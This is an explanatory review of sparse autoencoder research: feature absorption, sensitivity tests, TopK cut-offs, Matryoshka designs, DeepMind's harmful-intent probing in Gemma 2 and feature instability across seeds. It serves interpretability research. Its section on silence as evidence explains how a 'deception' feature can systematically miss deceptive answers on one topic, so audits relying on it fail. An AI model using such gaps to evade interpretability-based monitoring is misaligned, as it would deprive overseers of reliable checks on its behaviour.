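In the right-hand column, the general feature's encoder score on "short" is (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature is silent. The specific feature has an activation of √2, and √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c, so the reconstruction is still perfect. Only the penalty in the loss has changed, and it is lower, so training favors the dictionary in which the "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short".

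There is no compromise at which training would stop. Suppose the specific feature's direction is c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully merged), and the general feature supplies the missing 1 − δ. The penalty on "short" is then:

penalty / λ = (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty falls as δ rises, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result with a penalty that ignores the length of the decoder directions, so theirs falls from 2 to 1. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but merging still frees one of the k places for another feature.

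The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests this on synthetic data with four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder found all four. In the next test, the general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. On inputs with both, the general feature had an activation of 0 and the merged feature 1.42, almost exactly the calculated values. Over all inputs, merging lowers the penalty for these two concepts from 0.30 to 0.27, so a 10% reduction was enough to cause it.

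The general feature's decoder direction is still exactly p, so it matches the true direction perfectly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked such matches on synthetic data. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of the features that closely matched a true direction never fired when the true feature was present, and in a degraded autoencoder up to 77% never did. Absorption is one way this can happen.

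Real concepts vary in strength, and this produces a milder form. In the toy experiments, when the general concept's strength varied slightly from input to input, the merged feature could no longer supply exactly the right amount of it. The general feature then fired weakly to make up the difference:

| Strength of general concept | Specific concept | General feature's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Absent | 1.14 |
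| 1.00 | Present | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Present | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | Present | 0 |

A feature can fire weakly even when its concept is present at full strength, if another feature accounts for most of the concept. So a weak firing doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is weakly present or that the feature has picked up something unrelated.

The general feature can also fall silent when the overlap is imperfect. In another experiment, 5% of the specific concept's occurrences came without the general one. On inputs with both concepts, the general feature fired at 0.61 instead of 1 with a small penalty, and did not fire with a penalty four times as large.

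The merged solution needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, so one possible fix is to force the two to use the same directions. This removed absorption in the toy experiments. But according to a follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, autoencoders of this kind trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it. The fix also failed on toy data when the autoencoder had fewer features than there were concepts.

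A general feature can also take over from specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single direction for fruit. Suppose k such concepts are present at once, each adds its own component of length α to the shared direction, and every active feature costs λ. A single fruit feature costs λ and leaves an error of kα². Separate features cost kλ and leave none. The shared feature is cheaper when

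λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In all 30 synthetic test settings, the switch occurred within 15% of this value. A sparsity penalty can therefore silence either the general feature or the specific ones.

### Texts written to resemble a feature's examples

The first-letter test needs a concept with known members, which most labels don't have. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, start from the feature instead and use no label:

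1. Collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are its strongest firings, and the other five are a sample weighted towards strong ones. Cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the firing.
2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts with the same property.
3. Run the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

If the texts were generated from a feature's label, the feature's silence might only mean that the label was wrong. In an early trial, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this is because such labels are often too general.

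The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and dropped those that gave fewer than 15 passages in 2 million tokens. They also dropped any feature that fired on less than 90% of its own passages after those were shortened, since its silence on new texts might only reflect their short length. This left 2,061 features, so the results don't cover about four fifths of the sample, including all the rare features and those that depend on a long context.

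Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, some low scores will be due to chance, but if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or below. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was 0.24, so the interpretability score is little help in finding features that often fail to activate when their concept is present.

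The texts might also have been bad imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the annotators rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable. They rated all 16 control texts, which were written for other features, as unrelated or weakly related. This is good evidence that the features, and not the texts, are responsible for the low scores.

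Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 across Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million features, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The comparison is less exact because the filter removed 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, but the decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often features fire. It also appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they tested. Absorption should produce such a decline, because larger dictionaries have more features for specific concepts that can fire in place of a general one, but the test does not show why a feature failed to fire in each case.

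These figures are too favourable in one respect, because the new texts resemble passages on which the feature is already known to fire. The examples for feature 6510 would never include "short", and few texts modelled on them would either. The volcano feature from the first section would be tested on ten more vivid descriptions of eruptions and could get a perfect score. The test measures how reliably a feature fires on text like its own examples, which can be a much narrower category than its label.

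### The cut-off in TopK autoencoders

The limit on active features in a TopK autoencoder can also silence a feature whose score drops only slightly. Suppose that k is 3 and the highest scores on a sentence are 5.0, 3.1, 1.20, 1.18 and 1.15, so the first three features are active. If someone rewords the sentence and the third feature's score drops to 1.16 while the others stay the same, the fourth feature takes its place. The third feature's activation then falls from 1.20 to 0, although its score fell by only about 3%.

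Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that fired on a short text also fired on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. The autoencoders, for layer 8 of GPT-2, had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 features and a k of 32, 64 or 128, and the researchers trained each of the nine combinations three times.

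| Active features allowed (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with almost no gap at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The right-hand column counts texts where the lowest score kept was less than 0.01 above the next one. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128, so anyone who chose k by reconstruction error would pick the setting with the least reliable rare features. Dictionary size hardly mattered over this range, with averages between 0.57 and 0.59.

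A larger k may not help features stay active, because it also admits features with lower scores. These scores lie close together, so a small change can reorder many of them. In the group of active features closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity rose with L0, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies sample different firings. Tian and colleagues start mostly from a feature's strongest firings, while Huang and colleagues count every firing, including the weak ones that a larger k allows. Strong firings could become more reliable while a growing number of weak ones appear or disappear when the wording changes.

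"Rare" here refers to features that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. In the largest dictionary at k = 128, about 8,800 of the 11,900 features that ever fired did so on less than 0.5% of vectors, and the researchers left them out of the averages because they had too few examples. In a dictionary of millions, nearly every feature would be that rare. The test also averages the activations over each text before applying the autoencoder, although the autoencoder was trained on single tokens. Finally, a feature is sometimes right to stay silent. For example, a feature for the token "coff" should stop firing when a paraphrase turns "coffin" into "casket".

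Huang and colleagues propose a repair that adds a term to the training loss. For each feature i that is active on an original text, the term is

λ × max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

Here aᵢ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, and B is a kind of average of the scores of the eight features ranked just below the paraphrase's cut-off. The term is zero if aᵢ exceeds B by at least γ, which is 0.01. Otherwise training raises the feature's score or lowers the scores of the other eight.

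This repair raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to choose the settings, and barely changed the reconstruction error. A cruder alternative, widening the gap at the cut-off on every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced sensitivity. The repair produced a small gain on a Qwen model, from 0.929 to 0.946, and none on Gemma 2 9B, where the cut-off was already less crowded. Even where the repair worked best, rare features still failed to activate on over 40% of the held-out paraphrases. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the repaired features are more useful for interpreting a model.

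### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss adds up the five errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

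Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The formula leaves out a small extra term that keeps features from permanently ceasing to activate. BatchTopK enforces sparsity.

The "short" example shows why this should work. Suppose there are two levels, the inner one has only the general "starts with S" feature, and each level has a sparsity penalty with λ = 0.1. The inner level's error is 1 if this feature fires on "short", because the level reconstructs p but misses c, and 2 if the feature is silent, because the level reconstructs nothing.

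| Loss on "short" | Ordinary autoencoder | Two-level Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| General feature silent | 0.14 | 2.14 |

The general feature can no longer leave "short" to the specific one, because the inner level cannot use the specific one.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one feature per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and its female-names feature still fired on both.

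The drawbacks were modest, with the reconstruction accounting for 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72% and training taking about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also found that automated interpretability scores, the usual measure of label quality, were about the same as for BatchTopK, even though absorption on first letters differed tenfold. This is to be expected, because the test seldom includes the few words a feature skips.

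However, the inner levels are small dictionaries, which makes them prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the levels different weights in the loss improved the balance between the two, but both problems remained.

Matryoshka autoencoders were also among the seven designs whose sensitivity fell with size in the tests by Tian and colleagues, so preventing absorption on first letters is not enough to stop that decline. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka features can still be redundant and can differ between training runs.

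Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, gives reduced absorption as the reason. Researchers continue to propose alternatives. *C²R* (2026), for example, attributes absorption to ordinary training choosing the active features for each sample separately, and adds a term that rewards consistent choices across a batch.

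### Silence as evidence that a behaviour is absent

Absorption makes a feature's inactivity unreliable evidence that its concept is absent. For example, a model could be deceptive even though its "deception" feature is inactive. Absorption does not weaken the evidence from a firing. If feature 6510 fires, the word very probably starts with S, even if the feature fails to fire on "short".

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that a feature fires on 80% of these and on no others. If the feature is silent on an answer, the chance that the answer is deceptive falls from 1% to 0.2%. That is useful evidence if the misses are spread evenly across topics. But suppose the feature misses all the deceptive financial advice and nothing else, because a more specific feature fires on it instead, and that financial advice is deceptive as often as other answers. If the feature is silent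 on a piece of financial advice, the chance that the advice is deceptive is still 1%.

Checking more answers doesn't help if the feature always misses deception about a particular topic, such as money. If a feature with 80% sensitivity missed answers independently, it would be silent on ten deceptive answers in a row about once in ten million times. A feature that always misses deception about money will be silent on all ten if they all concern money, even if its average sensitivity is also 80%. An auditor therefore needs to know the sensitivity for the kind of text at issue. This is easy to measure for first letters, but *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* singles out deception as a case where absorption is especially troublesome, because there are no reliable labels to expose the gap.

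Defenders of autoencoders can reply that absorption stops one feature from firing on a concept but doesn't remove the concept from the dictionary. The merged feature still fires on "short", and its direction still contains p. A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggested comparing the texts that score highest along a feature's decoder direction with those on which its encoder fires, since a mismatch would be a sign of absorption. This works in the worked example, because "short" scores p · (p + c) = 1, the same as any other S word. In a real model, many other directions overlap with p, so the commenter expected the search to return more unrelated text, especially at weaker activations.

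With labelled examples, a linear probe is a more direct check, and a probe revealed the gap at "short". For a TopK autoencoder, an auditor can also look at a feature's score before the cut-off, which shows whether the feature narrowly missed the cut-off or had no evidence at all. The decoder search and the raw score don't help if the dictionary has no direction for the behaviour. To rule that out, an auditor has to test the feature on cases where the behaviour is known to occur.

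## The search for a harmful-intent feature in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues could find that the feature missed "short" because they knew which words start with S before they looked at any feature. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also started from a concept and searched for matching features, but chose one with more practical importance. They wanted to know whether autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B show when a user is asking for something harmful.

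The team had no known true features to check against, so they reasoned that good features should at least help with a task that people care about and can score. They also expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features has fewer accidental patterns to use, so it should generalise better.

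### Prompts and probes

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection for testing models' safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Some harmful prompts included wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words, so alarming words alone were not enough to identify a harmful prompt. The label described the request, so a harmful prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied with it.

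The validation set contained another 1,014 prompts of the same kind. A further 3,850 prompts were out-of-distribution, meaning that they came from other collections and used wordings and innocent tasks that were not in the training set. They included harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.

Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

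| What the probe could use | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Could not fit them | Below the full probe | Below the full probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 features | Fitted them | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the full probe |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.001 lower than with full activations | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

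Five features were enough to close most of the gap on familiar prompts. When the prompts changed, the sparse probes' performance dropped more than the full probe's, the opposite of what the team had expected. Two ways of choosing the features gave similar results.

The probe on the reconstruction could use every feature in the dictionary, so the limit on the number of features cannot explain its lower score. If the 0.048 is a difference in AUROC, this probe ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the probe on the full activations. The autoencoder had therefore discarded useful information, although this barely affected the probe's score on familiar prompts.

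One possible cause was the autoencoder's training data. The original Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Further training on real chats closed about half of the gap between the features and the full probe, and reduced the reconstruction's out-of-distribution loss to 0.039. Adding the task's prompts to this training made no significant difference, though the researchers say their setup may have been too noisy to show one.

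### No single variable

A linear probe could succeed even if the model has no variable for harmful intent, by adding up many weaker signs such as mentions of violence, a hostile tone or an oddly phrased request. Smith and colleagues think this is possible even with a perfect autoencoder, since their labels may not correspond to any simple combination of the model's own concepts.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a similar objection in the post's discussion. Marks would not necessarily expect a sparse probe to generalise much better than an ordinary one, even if an autoencoder split activations into understandable features with nothing missing. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether the autoencoder found the right concepts.

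An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has 100 independent features, each recovered perfectly, and each is on average half a standard deviation more active on harmful prompts. None of them represents harmful intent. If a probe adds up m of the features, and n of those still differ between harmful and harmless prompts, then for bell-shaped activations

AUROC = Φ(0.5 n / √(2m))

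where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that ten of the 20 features in the sparse probe stop being informative on new prompts.

| Features in the probe | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 or 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |

The single feature does badly, 20 features do fairly well until the prompts change, and the full set is nearly perfect throughout. This resembles DeepMind's result, even though nothing is wrong with the autoencoder in the example. But the example does not explain the loss in the reconstruction.

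Researchers could test this reading by training a probe on one kind of harm, such as fraud, and trying it on another, such as weapons. The probe should still work if it detects a variable shared across harms, but not if it adds up signs specific to fraud. DeepMind's out-of-distribution score is some evidence of a shared variable, but the new prompts differed mostly in source and wording, so they are a weaker test than a complete change of subject.

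### A variable that the autoencoder misses

The model may instead have a variable for harmful intent that the dictionary lacks or mixes with other concepts. Autoencoders can do worse than probes even when the variables certainly exist, as they do in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses activations built from known features. On the 4,096 most frequent of these features, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder design reached about 0.88.

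That comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and had a threshold tuned separately for each feature. But it does show that a weak match in the dictionary is not enough to conclude that the model lacks the variable.

The reconstruction offers a way to look for the missing part. If w is the probe's direction, its score on an activation vector x splits into two terms:

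w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

The term with x̂ comes from the features, and the other comes from the reconstruction error. If the error term separates harmful from harmless prompts, the autoencoder has dropped relevant information. That information could still be a collection of small signs, so researchers would also need to change the activations along the suspected direction and see whether the model's refusals change across many subjects. A direction that controls refusals but has no close match in the dictionary would be good evidence that the autoencoder missed a variable.

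The choice of direction matters for such a test. Another commenter on the post reported that directions from linear probes classify well but steer poorly, while the difference between the two groups' average activations works for both.

### Categories that belong to the model

A third possible reading is that the dictionary has a feature for the model's own category, which differs slightly from the one in the labels. A commenter called this category "schmarmful intent" and supposed that it had a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. A probe trained on the human labels would then predict those labels better than the feature would, even though the feature more accurately reflected what the model represents.

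The commenter proposed using the feature to predict the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. If the feature predicts refusals better than the human labels do, especially where the two disagree, that supports this reading. Refusal is an imperfect measure, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. Nobody in the discussion reported running the test.

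Smith and colleagues suspect that several causes act together. Their results do not distinguish between the three interpretations, although the loss in the reconstruction is hard to explain without some fault in the autoencoder.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Features might work unusually badly for harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared feature probes with other classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Two members of the DeepMind team were coauthors, so the paper is not fully independent of that team's study. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

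The experiment tested whether adding feature probes to a hypothetical practitioner's options improved the final score. The practitioner tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score if it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

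Features might help more when data is poor, so the researchers also tested probes with as few as two training examples, with class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and with up to half the labels flipped at random. On average, feature probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often generalised worse than logistic regression.

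In one of the eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, fired in all six languages tested. Testing the living-room feature only in English would not have shown that its label was too broad.

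A feature could also be useful when its label was wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but searching the labels for Italy would not have turned it up, because its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for features in detecting misuse of biology. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the same method on 60 datasets, the features' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also combine information from the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from a weak comparison.

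Newer autoencoder designs scored slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede Marks's point that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

### Features and human concept labels

Later studies compared features directly with human labels, without requiring the features to outperform alternatives. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. It used photographs of birds, annotated with details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes, annotated with the objects in them.

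They allowed up to three features to represent one concept together, and counted the concept as present if any of them fired. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and each of three features fires on 30 of these and on five other images, with no overlap. Each feature alone has an F1 of 0.44, but together they reach 0.88, so a search for one matching feature would have greatly underestimated how well the dictionary represents the concept.

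Groups of features did consistently better than single features, but much worse than linear probes. The embeddings therefore contained information about the labelled concepts that no small group of features captured.

A feature can match a concept's labels by responding to something that often accompanies the concept, such as the background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, then checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For TopK autoencoders trained on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but beyond a fairly small size their features responded less reliably to the edits, so choosing a dictionary by label agreement would have favoured less reliable features.

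Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked whether sets of active features reflect human categories in language models. They used classic psychology data in which people had sorted words into categories and rated how typical each was. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers measured the similarity of two words by the overlap of their active features:

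similarity = number of features active on both / number active on either

Grouping words by this measure recovered human categories no better than comparing the full activations, and the best result from features was usually a little worse. Within categories, the overlap had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality and was closer to the similarities in the model's activations.

This fits the idea that features follow the model's categories. But the full activations did poorly on typicality too, so the mismatch with human judgments may come from the model rather than the autoencoder. The measure also ignores how strongly each feature fires.

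Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's features stopped activating, and the losses grew with more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might have expected the features active on "shovel" to remain active and others for "yellow" to join them. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka autoencoders showed much the same pattern. Most of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had encoder scores near zero on the noun, so they had faded without strong evidence against them. If harmful intent behaves similarly, the features that mark it in a short request may stop activating when the request becomes more detailed.

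### Finding flaws in the data

Features were more helpful when Smith and colleagues used them to inspect the prompts. In an early version of the task, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that all the harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these cues before the main experiment.

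The linear probes also benefited from this cleaning. Without it, they would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalised worse, so the final comparison understates what the features contributed. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A feature that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have found this without an autoencoder, because an ordinary linear probe they ran over 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation.

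In another case, a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Many of the disputed sentences were indeed ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the difference may be due to the models' mistakes. Logistic regression also exposed the bad labels, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the autoencoder was trained without the labels and so could not learn their errors.

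Features still have a practical advantage here, because someone can use them to identify several separate cues that already have descriptions, while a linear probe combines its cues into one score. The features can also come from a different model, since the flaw is in the data.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In the same March 2025 post, the team said it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now. It called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other researchers had reported disappointing results from using features to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity also raised doubts. The few clear successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks.

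A reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* disputes the steering result. The dispute also led to a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and unclear features count against autoencoders, but thought that their losing to a linear probe should mostly lower expectations for interpretability in general. Marks argued that using a probe only as a classifier teaches nothing about how the model works, so if the probe succeeds, the task did not need interpretability. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters, and that a small gap between the autoencoder and the probe would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the features had missed the right concepts, either because the autoencoder was faulty or because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model.

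Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people use their understanding of features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this method to remove a gender cue from a classifier of biographies, without any data labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made the result less impressive. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rank features by their relevance to the task. Dropping the less relevant features raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the probes' AUC had fallen when the data changed.

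Someone replying to Marks compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which help people make partial sense of data, and doubted that autoencoders would find the directions a model really uses. Marks largely agreed, and said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably did need to change their minds a lot.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

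The team had not reversed its decision by July 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that it moved most of its effort to other topics after mainly negative results with autoencoders. Its work on probes has since contributed to the safeguards against misuse in Gemini, Google's main line of models. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 so that outside researchers could study autoencoders on newer models. Anthropic published further work on autoencoders in June 2026, on a turn-averaged version.

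## Features that change with training seed and dictionary size

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If features were the model's own concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different seed should learn the same features. Unlike DeepMind's test with harmful prompts, this check doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a concept.

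### Matching the features of two runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 30,000 in another. To match features, the paper uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

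A feature counted as shared if the algorithm gave it the same partner when run on the encoder directions and again on the decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, so the 0.7 cut-off alone does not explain the low figures.

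In nine training runs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had convincing labels. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87 on a test of how well its label distinguishes passages that activate it from passages that don't. The feature paired with it in another run, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. Shared features scored better on average, but a good label score doesn't mean that the same feature would appear in another run.

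### Design and sparsity

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features, and more overlap after longer training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual features across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had one with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several designs:

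| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU features are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active features but has a third as many unstable features, so good reconstruction does not require TopK's level of instability.

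A TopK dictionary can be almost impossible to reproduce across training seeds if too many features are active per token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The share of features that recurred in both other runs was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

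Features vary across seeds partly because standard training does not constrain how closely a feature's encoder and decoder directions align, and for many features the two end up nearly perpendicular. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of the two at 1 for every feature, which made features significantly more consistent across seeds.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Position*, a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. This is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of features that match. If two thirds of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.4, the average would also be 0.80. The result also comes from training settings chosen because they gave the highest consistency. *Position* ranks TopK above ReLU, the reverse of the order in the table, partly because its ReLU dictionaries had many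 rarely active features that matched poorly.

The results by frequency are more informative than the average. Features that fired fewer than about two times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Similar directions also tended to have similar labels. A language model rated how close the labels of matched features were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3, and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

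### San Francisco and the London boroughs

Features also change when the dictionary grows. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in one of 4 million and eleven narrower ones in one of 34 million. This is called feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover subjects that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, while the smallest had nothing similar there.

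The researchers found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in even the largest dictionary, although Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a feature, they gave Sonnet a phrase that named the concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet write labels for them. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. A borough feature with a bad label would therefore count as missing.

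Whether a concept had a feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found roughly the same threshold in each. A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if

frequency of the concept > about 1 / (number of features that ever fire)

Most features in the 34-million dictionary never fired, and the threshold for a concept to have a feature was about one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to cover a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If the same share of features never fired, it would need nearly 3 billion in total. If the training data had to include each concept 1,000 times, it would also need to contain a trillion tokens. A dangerous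 but rarely discussed subject could easily be too rare to have a feature in any existing dictionary.

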